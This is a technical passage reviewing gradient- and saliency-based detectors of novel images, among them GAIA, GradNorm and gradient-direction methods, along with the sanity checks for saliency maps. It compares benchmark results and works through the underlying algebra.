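GAIA-A starts from the weights Grad-CAM gives to feature maps. Each weight is the average of the gradients over all positions in a map. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, these averages were noisier for novel images and included more outliers. They can disagree with GAIA-Z. In the two grids above, the average is 1.1/9, or 0.12, for the familiar image but only 0.1/9, or 0.01, for the novel one, because its positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. On the averages alone, the familiar image would look more abnormal.

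The final version of GAIA-A splits the gradient into two parts:

$$a_{kl}=\frac{|\bar g_{kl}|}{\sqrt{|\bar h|}}$$

Here $\bar g_{kl}$ is the average gradient of the network's last feature map with respect to feature map $A^{kl}$. The other part, $\bar h$, is the average gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the last feature map. This sum includes the log-probabilities of all $C$ classes, so GAIA-A does not depend only on the predicted class. As in GAIA-Z, the Frobenius norm then combines the values of all the feature maps.

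The denominator turns out to contain a measure of confidence. Differentiating the combined score with respect to the raw score $S_j$ of class $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial S_j}\sum_c \log p_c = 1 - C\,p_j$$

With ten classes, a network that gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has derivatives of −8.1 and 0.9. If it gives every class 0.1, they are all zero, and so is $\bar h$. Dividing by $\sqrt{|\bar h|}$ therefore tends to raise the novelty score when the network is unsure. For example, if $|\bar g_{kl}|$ is 0.2, lowering $|\bar h|$ from 4 to 0.25 raises the result from 0.1 to 0.4. (GradNorm, another gradient-based detector, uses a loss with the same derivatives up to a constant factor.)

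On ImageNet, combining the numerator and denominator gave an AUROC of 91.90%, compared with 84.62% for the numerator alone and 84.46% for the denominator alone. Using only the predicted class, which is closer to Grad-CAM's own weights, gave 78.08%.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The researchers tested both detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes). For the CIFAR sets, they used ResNet-34 and a wider network, WideResNet-40. The novel images were house-number digits (SVHN), small photographs of objects (TinyImageNet), scenes (LSUN and Places) and textures. For ImageNet-1K, they used BiT-S, a network published by Google, and the novel images came from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes (SUN and Places) and a set of textures.

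The table shows averages over the novel datasets. Each cell gives FPR95, here the share of novel images that the detector accepts as familiar, followed by AUROC. The last column shows the earlier detector with the lowest FPR95. ASH, ODIN and ReAct adjust the network's activations or its input before measuring its confidence, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest familiar images in the network's feature space.

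| Familiar images and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3.26 / 99.28 | 12.73 / 97.53 | ASH, 26.36 / 94.40 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 17.96 / 96.72 | 18.78 / 96.55 | ODIN, 37.09 / 91.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29.10 / 94.93 | 68.97 / 86.42 | ReAct, 74.51 / 81.76 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 38.63 / 90.30 | 36.29 / 93.37 | KNN, 66.13 / 80.39 |
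| ImageNet-1K, BiT-S | 52.92 / 86.89 | 37.42 / 91.90 | ASH, 32.18 / 93.43 |

GAIA-Z performed best on CIFAR with ResNet-34 and, narrowly, on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-40. GAIA-A performed best on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-40 and outperformed GAIA-Z on ImageNet.

According to the abstract, GAIA reduces FPR95 by 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR-100. These are percentage points, from 26.36% to 3.26% and from 74.51% to 29.10%, both with ResNet-34. The relative reductions are larger, at 88% and 61%. The 17.28% reduction on ImageNet is also in percentage points, from 54.70% with GradNorm to 37.42% with GAIA-A, or 32% in relative terms. ASH did about five points better than GAIA-A on ImageNet, though the researchers object that ASH needs careful tuning.

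Novelty and error coincide more closely in these tests than in driving. The novel objects are supposed to belong to none of the classifier's classes, so any label it gives them is wrong. The tests don't show whether the scores also rise on familiar images that the classifier mislabels.

### Which novel images GAIA-Z misses

The averages hide large differences between the novel datasets. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z accepted only 11.32% of the textures but between 64% and 71% of the images in each of the other three sets. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-40, it accepted 15.19% of the house-number digits but 87.06% of the TinyImageNet photographs. A detector that uses only the highest class probability did better on those photographs, accepting 76.94%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, GAIA-Z did well on far novelty and badly on near novelty.

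One possible explanation is that GAIA-Z partly responds to how much of the image contains detail. A close-up of gravel has detail everywhere, which could keep units active across the whole feature map, whereas a photograph of a bird often has a plain sky in the background. If this is right, a familiar bird in front of dense leaves should also get a high score. Comparing familiar images with plain and busy backgrounds would test this.

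The choice of layers also matters. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 67.06% using only the first of ResNet-34's four blocks of layers, and 98.75% using only the last. On ImageNet, the first block gave 49.62%, no better than chance. The useful information is evidently deep in the network, so detectors that use gradients with respect to pixels may do poorly.

The GAIA researchers chose which layers to use, although the paper describes both detectors as free of hyperparameters, or settings that someone has to choose. They used all four blocks for the CIFAR results and only the last for ImageNet, where that choice gave the lowest FPR95. Using all four blocks on ImageNet would have raised GAIA-A's FPR95 from 37.42% to 42.38% and GAIA-Z's from 52.92% to 63.28%.

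### Reruns by another team

In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of GAIA against their own detector and about a dozen others on publicly available networks. Their detector computes the average parameter gradient for each class of familiar images, then measures how much of a new image's gradient lies in the directions these averages span.

For each set of familiar images, the experiments compared a network trained only on that set with one first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. The two had similar accuracy on familiar images.

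| Familiar images | Network | Trained first on ImageNet-21k | GAIA-A AUROC | GAIA-Z AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | no | 85.81 | 88.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNetV2-50 | yes | 81.32 | 63.97 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNetV2-50 | no | 87.85 | 72.72 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNetV2-101 | yes | 47.42 | 68.71 |

GAIA still performed reasonably well without the extra training. On CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z accepted 51.26% of novel images, compared with 29.10% originally, although the networks and some of the novel datasets were different. Its lead over other methods was also less than 7 percentage points instead of 45, as a method based on principal components accepted 57.78%.

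After the extra training, GAIA-A's AUROC on ImageNet was slightly below chance. On CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z's AUROC was well below chance on one set of LSUN scenes, at 37.74%, and slightly below on two other sets of scenes. These novel images tended to have more zeros than the familiar ones, the reverse of the original observation. Reversing the score wouldn't have solved the problem, because textures and digits still had fewer zeros, with AUROCs of 92.62% and 81.78%. This is strong evidence against treating the shortage of zeros as a general law. Smooth activations aren't the cause, since these networks use ReLUs.

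Seleznova and colleagues distinguish detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, such as GAIA, from those that check whether an image resembles familiar ones in some feature space. They think training on a large, general collection of images gives a network features that suppress the abnormal behaviour. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training. The two ImageNet networks also differ in depth, with 50 and 101 layers, and the two CIFAR-100 networks have different designs. The larger collection may also have included images similar to the supposedly novel ones, which would then not have been entirely new to the network.

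### Smooth activations

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), or the similar GELU. At z = −3, the slope of a ReLU is 0, but the slope of the SiLU is about −0.09. The SiLU's slope is zero at only one point, so an input almost never blocks a route completely.

This undermines the basis of GAIA-Z. If no gradient is exactly zero, both grids in the earlier example score 9/9, and every image gets the same novelty score. Rounding may still produce some zeros, but these would depend on numerical precision. An engineer could count only the gradients above a small cutoff, but the scores would depend on the cutoff. The two grids still score 2/9 and 7/9 with a cutoff of 0.01, but both score 2/9 with a cutoff of 0.15.

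*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the six networks it uses, two have GELUs, two have SiLUs, one has ReLUs and one mixes ReLUs with smooth components. This is less of a problem for GAIA-A, because an average does not depend on exact zeros.

*GAIA* reports that its method performs worse on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another through attention. The paper cites the way these networks encode position as the cause, and notes that researchers rarely apply attribution methods to them. For GAIA-Z, a simpler explanation may be that standard vision transformers use GELUs, which rarely produce exact zeros.

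The paper's second reason has weakened since then. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) makes gradient-based saliency maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and extends the method to vision transformers that classify images. However, a method that makes good-looking maps won't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs well.

Gradients can still help to detect novel inputs to transformers, though they seem to add only a little. *GROOD* (2023) describes a detector that compares an input's gradients with those of familiar images, using an artificial example of a novel input as a reference point. With ImageNet as the familiar set and a standard vision transformer, the detector had an AUROC of 76.47% on near novelty and 90.84% on far novelty, compared with 74.11% and 90.60% for KNN, which uses no gradients. On Swin-T, another transformer, the detector led KNN by 4.5 points on near novelty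 and trailed it by half a point on far novelty.

### Relevance in place of gradients

A more direct successor to GAIA measures how much each neuron contributes to the output. Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. For neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer, with activation $a_j$ and weight $w_{jc}$ to class $c$, the relevance is

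$$r_j=\sum_c \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kc}}\,\hat y_c$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the network's prediction for class $c$ and the sum over $k$ includes the bias. Their detector, NERO, averages the relevance values of familiar images in each class. It then measures how far a new image is from the nearest average, and adds a term for the relevance of the bias. Finally, it multiplies the result by the total activation of the least relevant neurons.

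It is unclear how much relevance adds to the activations. If $\hat y_c$ were the raw class score, it would equal the denominator and cancel it, leaving $r_j = a_j\sum_c w_{jc}$, which is the activation times a fixed number, the same as the attributions of a linear model. The bias would then have the same relevance for every image. But Chhetri and colleagues found that the bias's relevance helped to separate novel images from familiar ones, so their program presumably uses probabilities or some other version of the output. They don't compare the detector with a version that uses plain activations in the same way.

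NERO was tested on images of the digestive tract. In one dataset, three classes of healthy landmarks were familiar and the other five classes, such as polyps, were novel. On DeiT, a vision transformer, NERO accepted 18.96% of the novel images as familiar, the lowest share of any method tested. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distances between ordinary features, had a higher AUROC (94.50% against 92.73%). On a more varied dataset of the same size, with 27 classes, NERO was best on both measures with DeiT but still accepted 76.74% of the novel images. The study doesn't include GAIA, though Anthony and colleagues tested GAIA-A on medical images.

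The pictures in the study match the intuition behind GAIA. Relevance is concentrated on landmarks in familiar images, and is fainter and more spread out in novel ones. But these are selected examples from two pairs of classes.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses *attribution* in a different sense from saliency. It makes small changes to a network's weights and measures how much the output probabilities change. It doesn't measure which parts of an image matter, and it produces no map. The version that did better on far novelty had AUROCs of 85.2% for near and 93.9% for far novelty on CIFAR-10, and 76.9% and 86.2% on CIFAR-100. Its far-novelty results were better than those of the standard detectors it was compared with.

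### Vision-language models

Detectors can make other comparisons when they use models that combine images and text. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), which doesn't use saliency maps, fine-tunes CLIP on a few familiar examples and keeps the original version as well. It then measures how well an image matches the familiar classes in both versions. A novel image might match a familiar class in the fine-tuned version because of a shortcut, but to pass as familiar it would also have to match well in the original.

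*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) studies vision-language models that answer a question about an image even when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. In a preliminary experiment, it describes Grad-CAM maps from six late layers of a large vision transformer for relevant, unrelated and blank images. Blank and unrelated images could still produce meaningless bright spots, and the model attended to whatever stood out in the picture, whether or not it was relevant to the question. The attention maps could be sparse for both right and wrong answers, so counting how much of a map is active would not be a reliable test.

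## GradNorm and whether the gradient does the detecting

*GAIA* reports its improvement on ImageNet relative to GradNorm, a method that doesn't use saliency maps. GradNorm computes the parameter gradient, the derivative of a loss with respect to the network's weights, for a single new image without updating the weights.

In the linear model f(x) = w·x, the attribution gradient is always w, but the derivative with respect to each weight wᵢ is xᵢ, so the parameter gradient is the image itself and changes with the input. But a parameter gradient has one number per weight, not one per pixel, and a convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the whole image, so the gradient doesn't show which parts of the image influenced the output.

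Detectors based on parameter gradients, like those based on saliency maps, assume that gradients contain information about an unfamiliar image that the network's ordinary output does not. For GradNorm, we can check this assumption with a few lines of algebra.

### A loss without a correct label

A loss normally compares the network's prediction with the correct label, which a detector doesn't have. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, got around this by comparing the prediction with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $p_c$ for the predicted probability of class $c$, it is

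$$L=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c-\log C$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, −log p, averaged over every possible label. The second is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

GradNorm computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values (the L1 norm). Huang and colleagues expected a high total for familiar images. For a familiar image, a network usually gives most of the probability to one class, so making the prediction uniform would take a large change. A low total therefore counts as a sign of novelty.

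The GradNorm experiments used the same BiT-S network and four novel datasets as the later GAIA experiments. At the usual threshold, GradNorm wrongly accepted 54.70% of the novel images. Energy, the best earlier method tested, accepted 71.03%. (Energy combines the raw class scores $f_c$ into one number, $\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$.) The softmax baseline, which uses only the highest class probability, accepted 76.96%. GradNorm also beat Energy on a different network, DenseNet-121, where it accepted 41.00% of the novel images and Energy accepted 51.29%.

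GradNorm's results depended heavily on which gradients and which norm it used. Using the gradients of all the layers raised the share of novel inputs it accepted from 54.70% to 69.35%, and using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, raised it to 76.83%. Huang and colleagues compared these options on the same novel datasets they used in the main test, so the 54.70% is probably slightly too low. GradNorm was also less accurate on bigger networks, accepting 66.20% on a version of BiT-S three times as wide.

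### The score as a product

The last layer turns a list of features $h_1,\dots,h_m$ into class scores:

$$f_c=\sum_i W_{ic}h_i+b_c$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is simply the predicted probability minus the uniform one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c}=p_c-\frac{1}{C}$$

A weight $W_{ic}$ affects only the score $f_c$, and it does so in proportion to $h_i$. By the chain rule,

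$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ic}}=h_i\left(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

Every entry of the gradient is a feature times a difference in probability, so the sum of the absolute values splits into two factors:

$$\sum_i\sum_c|h_i|\left|p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right|=\|h\|_1\cdot\|p-u\|_1$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution. The first factor measures how strongly the image activates the last features, and the second measures how far the prediction is from uniform.

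Suppose there are three classes and an image has $\|h\|_1$ = 10. If the network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the differences from 1/3 are 0.567, 0.283 and 0.283. They add up to 1.133, and multiplying by $\|h\|_1$ gives a score of about 11.3. If it predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the differences add up to 0.133 and the score is about 1.3. A novel image that the network mistakes for a familiar class with the same 0.9 confidence also scores about 11.3 if its $\|h\|_1$ is 10. GradNorm can catch such an image only if its $\|h\|_1$ is smaller.

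Scaling up an image makes this worse, because the features usually grow along with the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described. Both factors would then make an extremely bright image look more familiar.

With many classes, the second factor can also be close to its maximum when the prediction is far from certain. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one class a probability of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each. The distance from uniform is then 1.978, compared with 1.998 for complete certainty. A high value is reasonable for a photograph of a dog whose breed is unclear, since the dog is familiar. But an unknown animal that resembles eleven known ones would also get a high value, and only the size of its features could show that it is unfamiliar.

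### Doing without the gradient

Huang and colleagues derived this product themselves and considered it a strength because it combines information from the features and the output. The product did much better on ImageNet than either factor alone, where the feature factor accepted 71.00% of novel images and the output factor accepted 73.18%.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, drew a different conclusion from the same equation. The network already computes $h$ and $p$ to make its prediction, and multiplying their norms gives exactly the GradNorm score. The gradient led researchers to this useful formula, but computing it adds nothing to the detection.

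Igoe and colleagues then tried other products of the same kind. They also tested a new gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the size of the gradient over all possible labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. The small-dataset tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, in all six pairings of a familiar set with a novel one. The ImageNet tests used the same network and novel datasets as Huang and colleagues.

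| Score | AUROC, small datasets | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform alone | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| Energy alone | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| GradNorm (features × distance from uniform) | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Features × Energy | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 69.4 |

On the small datasets, GradNorm did better without its feature factor, $\|h\|_1$, by an average of 2.9 points. The factor helped in only one of the six pairings, with CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN as novel. But the average difference is small compared with the variation between pairings, so it doesn't establish that the output alone is generally better. On ImageNet, the feature factor helped, and its product with Energy beat GradNorm on all four novel datasets.

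Igoe and colleagues got an even higher AUROC on ImageNet, 91.7%, by replacing the L1 norm of the features with another norm. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the norm using the test data. Their argument doesn't depend on that result, however, because the equation for the last layer is an identity and would hold even if GradNorm had the best score in the table.

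The identity doesn't cover the gradients of earlier layers, which also depend on earlier features and on which units are active. Igoe and colleagues have only experimental evidence about those gradients. GradNorm's average AUROC was 89.2% using all the weights and 90.6% using only the last layer's, and the choice made little difference for most of the other gradient scores.

### Larger or smaller gradients for novel images

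In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients, the opposite of GradNorm. They reasoned that during training, a network makes large adjustments when it lacks the features to represent an image. Their example is a network that knows only dogs and horses. If the network had to call a familiar image a "car", it would only need to connect existing features to a new label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, so its gradients should be larger.

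Both arguments sound plausible, and for a given set of features, the choice of label decides which one is right. For the classification loss, the last layer's gradient has an L1 norm of $\|h\|_1$ times the distance between the prediction and the label. Here are the two predictions from the earlier example again, both with $\|h\|_1$ = 10:

| Label | Confident, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Unsure, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
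|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as in GradNorm | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| The predicted class | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Average over predicted probabilities, as in ExGrad | 3.7 | 13.2 |

A confident prediction is far from uniform but close to the label of the predicted class. So if novel images make a network less sure, they give smaller gradients in the first row and larger ones in the other two. Huang and colleagues saw this reversal on ImageNet when they used the predicted class as the label. The scores of familiar and novel images also overlapped much more.

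Another weakness of the predicted-class and ExGrad versions is that their two factors can push the score in opposite directions. If novel images have weaker features, the feature factor lowers the score while the uncertainty raises it. In the example, an unsure prediction with $\|h\|_1$ = 2.8 would get an ExGrad score of 3.7, the same as the confident familiar image. This might explain why ExGrad did so badly on ImageNet, although Igoe and colleagues suspect the large number of classes is the cause.

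Lee and AlRegib used neither of these labels. Their label marks every class as correct at once, which no training image does. They call it a confounding label. They combined it with binary cross-entropy, a loss that judges each class separately, and with every class marked as correct it reduces to

$$J=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\log\hat y_c$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. If these probabilities come from a softmax, this is GradNorm's loss apart from the constant. Igoe and colleagues describe the two methods as sharing a loss, which would be correct in that case. But binary cross-entropy usually goes with a sigmoid, which turns each class score into a probability independently of the others. The size of the derivative for class $c$ is then $(1-\hat y_c)/C$.

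With a sigmoid and the all-ones label, a novel image can have a smaller or larger gradient than a familiar one, depending on the general level of the scores. Suppose a network with ten classes gives a familiar image a score of 5 for one class and −5 for the rest. The sizes of the derivatives add up to 0.89. For a novel image with a score of 0 for every class, they add up to 0.50, and for one with −5 for every class, to 0.99.

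The larger gradients that Lee and AlRegib reported are therefore an experimental finding about certain networks, and image brightness may explain part of the effect. They first demonstrated it with a network trained on MNIST, whose images are mostly black. In the first layer, each weight's gradient is a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a signal from the later layers, so black pixels contribute nothing. Bright colour photographs would tend to give larger gradients even if their content were no harder to represent. Testing the network on dark photographs, or training it on digits with a light background, would show how much brightness contributes.

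Brightness can't explain every result, because *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) also reports larger gradients for adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which look almost the same as the originals under most of the attacks used. The activations in the same layers differed much less. A follow-up study, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), compared networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gap between familiar and novel images shrank as the training images became more complex, which the paper attributes to the richer features that a network learns from varied images.

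### A detector that learns from novel examples

The detector in these three papers computes the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each set of weights and biases, and passes the resulting list to a small network. That network is trained on labelled examples of familiar and novel images, so it can use a difference in gradient size whether novel images have larger or smaller gradients. GradNorm has no such training and fails if the difference is not in the direction it assumes.

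This makes the detector's high scores hard to compare with GradNorm's. Lee and AlRegib reported an AUROC of 99.84% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel one, but the detector had trained on gradients from other house-number images. Even with that advantage, the detector sometimes did worse than the softmax baseline. In the 2023 study, with CIFAR-100 as the novel set, it reached 85.78% on ResNet-18, while the baseline reached 87.71%.

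Huang and colleagues tested the earlier version on ImageNet with random noise in place of the novel training examples. It accepted 70.15% of novel images, compared with 54.70% for GradNorm, but did better on textures (43.39% against 61.42%). Noise and textures both have fine detail everywhere, so a detector trained on one may detect the other more easily.

Igoe and colleagues tried to test the idea that gradients reveal a need for new features. They reasoned that a network could fit an artificial label for one image without learning anything general about images, so they made the task more realistic by adding one training image from each class to the loss. If new features mattered, gradients from the whole network should have been more informative than gradients from the last layer. Instead, the average AUROC was 78.7% for the whole network and 92.5% for the last layer.

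That is weaker evidence against the idea than it might seem. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if the program uses the same training images each time, they add the same numbers to the gradient of every test image. This shifts the gradient without measuring how hard it would be to learn the new image alongside the old ones. One could measure that by training the network for a few steps on the combined set and checking how much its weights change.

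### GradNorm on other networks

Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-20. GradNorm accepted 28.39% of novel images on average, while the softmax baseline accepted 60.53%. *GAIA* reports the opposite ranking for ResNet-34, with GradNorm accepting 64.31% and the baseline 50.58%.

The two tests used partly different novel datasets, and Huang and colleagues' average benefits from one very easy set, small crops of LSUN scenes, of which GradNorm accepted only 0.23%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the results also differ on the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and house numbers as novel, five tests of GradNorm gave very different AUROCs:

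| Test | Network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | a publicly available classifier | 99.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 96.66 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | DenseNet | 88.75 |
| *GAIA* | ResNet-34 | 76.08 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | 59.43 |

The last three results come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may have put less effort into GradNorm. Still, both teams found it weak on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet.

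In the 2023 study, changing the network reversed GradNorm's ranking. With house numbers as the familiar set, its AUROC on ResNet-18 was between 97.30% and 98.10% for all six novel datasets. On DenseNet, it was between 37.66% and 42.45%, so GradNorm tended to rank novel images as more familiar than the familiar ones. The softmax baseline worked well on the same DenseNet, with an AUROC of 91.42% when CIFAR-100 was the novel set. The network's confidence was evidently a good guide, so the feature factor probably caused the reversal. Features can be larger for novel images, and ordinary training does not prevent this.

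GradNorm's lead on CIFAR-100 in the original paper also depended on the LSUN crops. GradNorm accepted 56.10% of novel images on average, well below Energy's 70.57%. Without the crops, its average would be 74.4%, slightly worse than the Mahalanobis method's 73.6%.

### Using the direction of the gradient

A norm reduces millions of numbers to one, so GradNorm's failures don't show that the full gradient is useless. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites Igoe and colleagues among the studies that mostly looked at the gradient's size, and uses its direction as well. For example, with the same features, the predictions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) give the same GradNorm score, but their gradients point in different directions because the predictions favor different classes.

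Wu and colleagues also do without a label. They differentiate the negative of the Energy score, $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, with respect to all the weights. For the last layer, this gives entries of the form $-h_i p_c$. Their absolute values add up to $\|h\|_1$ because the probabilities sum to one, so the gradient's direction contains information about the prediction but its L1 norm does not.

The gradient of a ResNet-18 has about 11 million entries, and distances between such long lists tend to be uninformative. Wu and colleagues shorten them in three steps:

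1. Subtract the average gradient of the training images and, for most of the networks, rescale each entry by how much it varies.
2. Find a small number of directions that capture most of the variation among familiar gradients. On CIFAR-10 they mostly used 200 principal components, and on ImageNet the average gradient of each of the 1,000 classes.
3. Describe a new image by its position along these directions, and pass this shorter list to an existing detector.

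Much of the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images comes from step 2. On CIFAR-10, the part of the gradient outside the span of the 200 directions was 8% of its length for familiar test images, but 87% for images of house numbers. The average distance from an image's gradient to the nearest training gradient was 1.32 for familiar test images and 1.87 for house numbers in the full space, compared with 0.49 and 1.84 in the reduced space. Seleznova and colleagues' detector, which also uses class-average gradients, exploits the same difference.

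Wu and colleagues ran existing detectors on both the reduced gradients and the network's ordinary features. The table gives the average FPR95 with ImageNet as the familiar set. The last two columns show KNN alone.

| Network | Best detector, features | Best detector, gradients | KNN, features | KNN, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70 | 23.03 | 56.30 | 43.43 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11 | 43.16 | 86.50 | 65.32 |
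| DenseNet-121 | 43.47 | 37.96 | 88.86 | 70.00 |
| Vision transformer | 29.17 | 23.75 | 60.43 | 56.25 |

Gradients did better in every row, which is the best evidence that they can be useful. The KNN comparison is cleaner because the best gradient detectors also trained an additional classifier on the reduced gradients.

The ResNet-50 result needs some caution, though. With the additional classifier, the gradient detectors accepted 0.00% of the novel images from Places. On SUN, the other set of scenes, they accepted between 45% and 68%, and on the other three networks they accepted at least 35% of the Places images. A perfect score on one of two similar datasets, with only one network, looks more like a quirk of the image files or their processing than an ability to recognise unfamiliar scenes. Without Places, the best gradient detector would average 30.7% on ResNet-50, and the best feature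 detector 29.8%. The gains on the other networks, between five and seven points, don't depend on this result.

On CIFAR-10, the gradients' advantage was under one point on three of the four networks and 11 points on MobileNet-v2. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that features sometimes work better.

Even a consistent advantage wouldn't prove that the gradient is necessary. The ordinary features in these tests come from near the end of the network, whereas the gradient of all the weights also reflects activity in earlier layers. A fairer comparison would collect features from every layer and reduce them the same way as the gradient. If gradients still did better, the backward pass would be contributing something useful.

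The backward pass is also slow. On ResNet-50, it took 747 of the 748 milliseconds the detector needed per image, on a machine with four graphics cards. GradNorm's score only requires multiplying two norms after the network has made its prediction.

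## Tests of whether saliency maps follow the model and the input

Igoe and colleagues used a few lines of algebra to work out what the gradient adds to GradNorm. Most saliency maps are too complicated for that, so researchers have tested them experimentally, usually by damaging a network and checking whether its maps change. If the maps stay the same, they can't depend on what the network learned, and a novelty detector that uses them is responding to the image instead.

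### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the shuffled data. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The random-steering check by Chen and colleagues follows the same logic, although it compared only one pair of maps.

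For ImageNet, the researchers randomised a classifier called Inception v3 in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

They compared the maps before and after with four measures. One was SSIM, and two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which checks whether sorting the pixels by value gives the same order in both maps (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). One version kept the signs of the values and the other dropped them. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four gave values close to zero when a gradient map was compared with random noise, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

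### Maps that barely changed

The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient map sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which produces much cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also stayed almost the same. In one example, a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones gave virtually the same map as a network with random weights.

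For gradient times input, the result depended on whether the rank correlation was computed on signed or absolute values. With signed values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. With absolute values, it stayed well above zero, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several steps of randomization. The same was true of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and then multiplies by the input.

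The multiplication explains the resemblance. The black background pixels in an MNIST image have a value of 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore shows up in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that this step carries the structure of the input into the map regardless of the weights. They also found that the results for images don't carry over directly to text.

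Grad-CAM passed, but its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM compares small windows, and Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth maps may have little detail within each one. An engineer who used SSIM to compare Grad-CAM maps could therefore miss a change in the model that another measure would detect.

Adebayo and colleagues say the failed methods are inadequate for finding outliers, among other tasks. That is slightly too strong, because a detector can find some outliers from the image alone, as SelfOracle did in bad weather. But then the saliency map takes a lot of computation just to process the image, and the detector can't use the network's knowledge to ignore clouds and shop signs.

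### How a map can redraw the image

Guided Backpropagation can produce a recognisable image of a bird even when the network's weights are random. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a random three-layer network, then more realistic ones, and concluded that the method partly recovers the input image. DeconvNet, an older method with a similar rule, does the same.

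In a toy version, the input is a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and there are four untrained filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears in two units, one with output weight +1 and the other with output weight −1. A unit is on if its filter's weighted sum of the pixels is positive, so only the units with the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are on.

| Method | Sum over the units that are on | Map |
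|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) + (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

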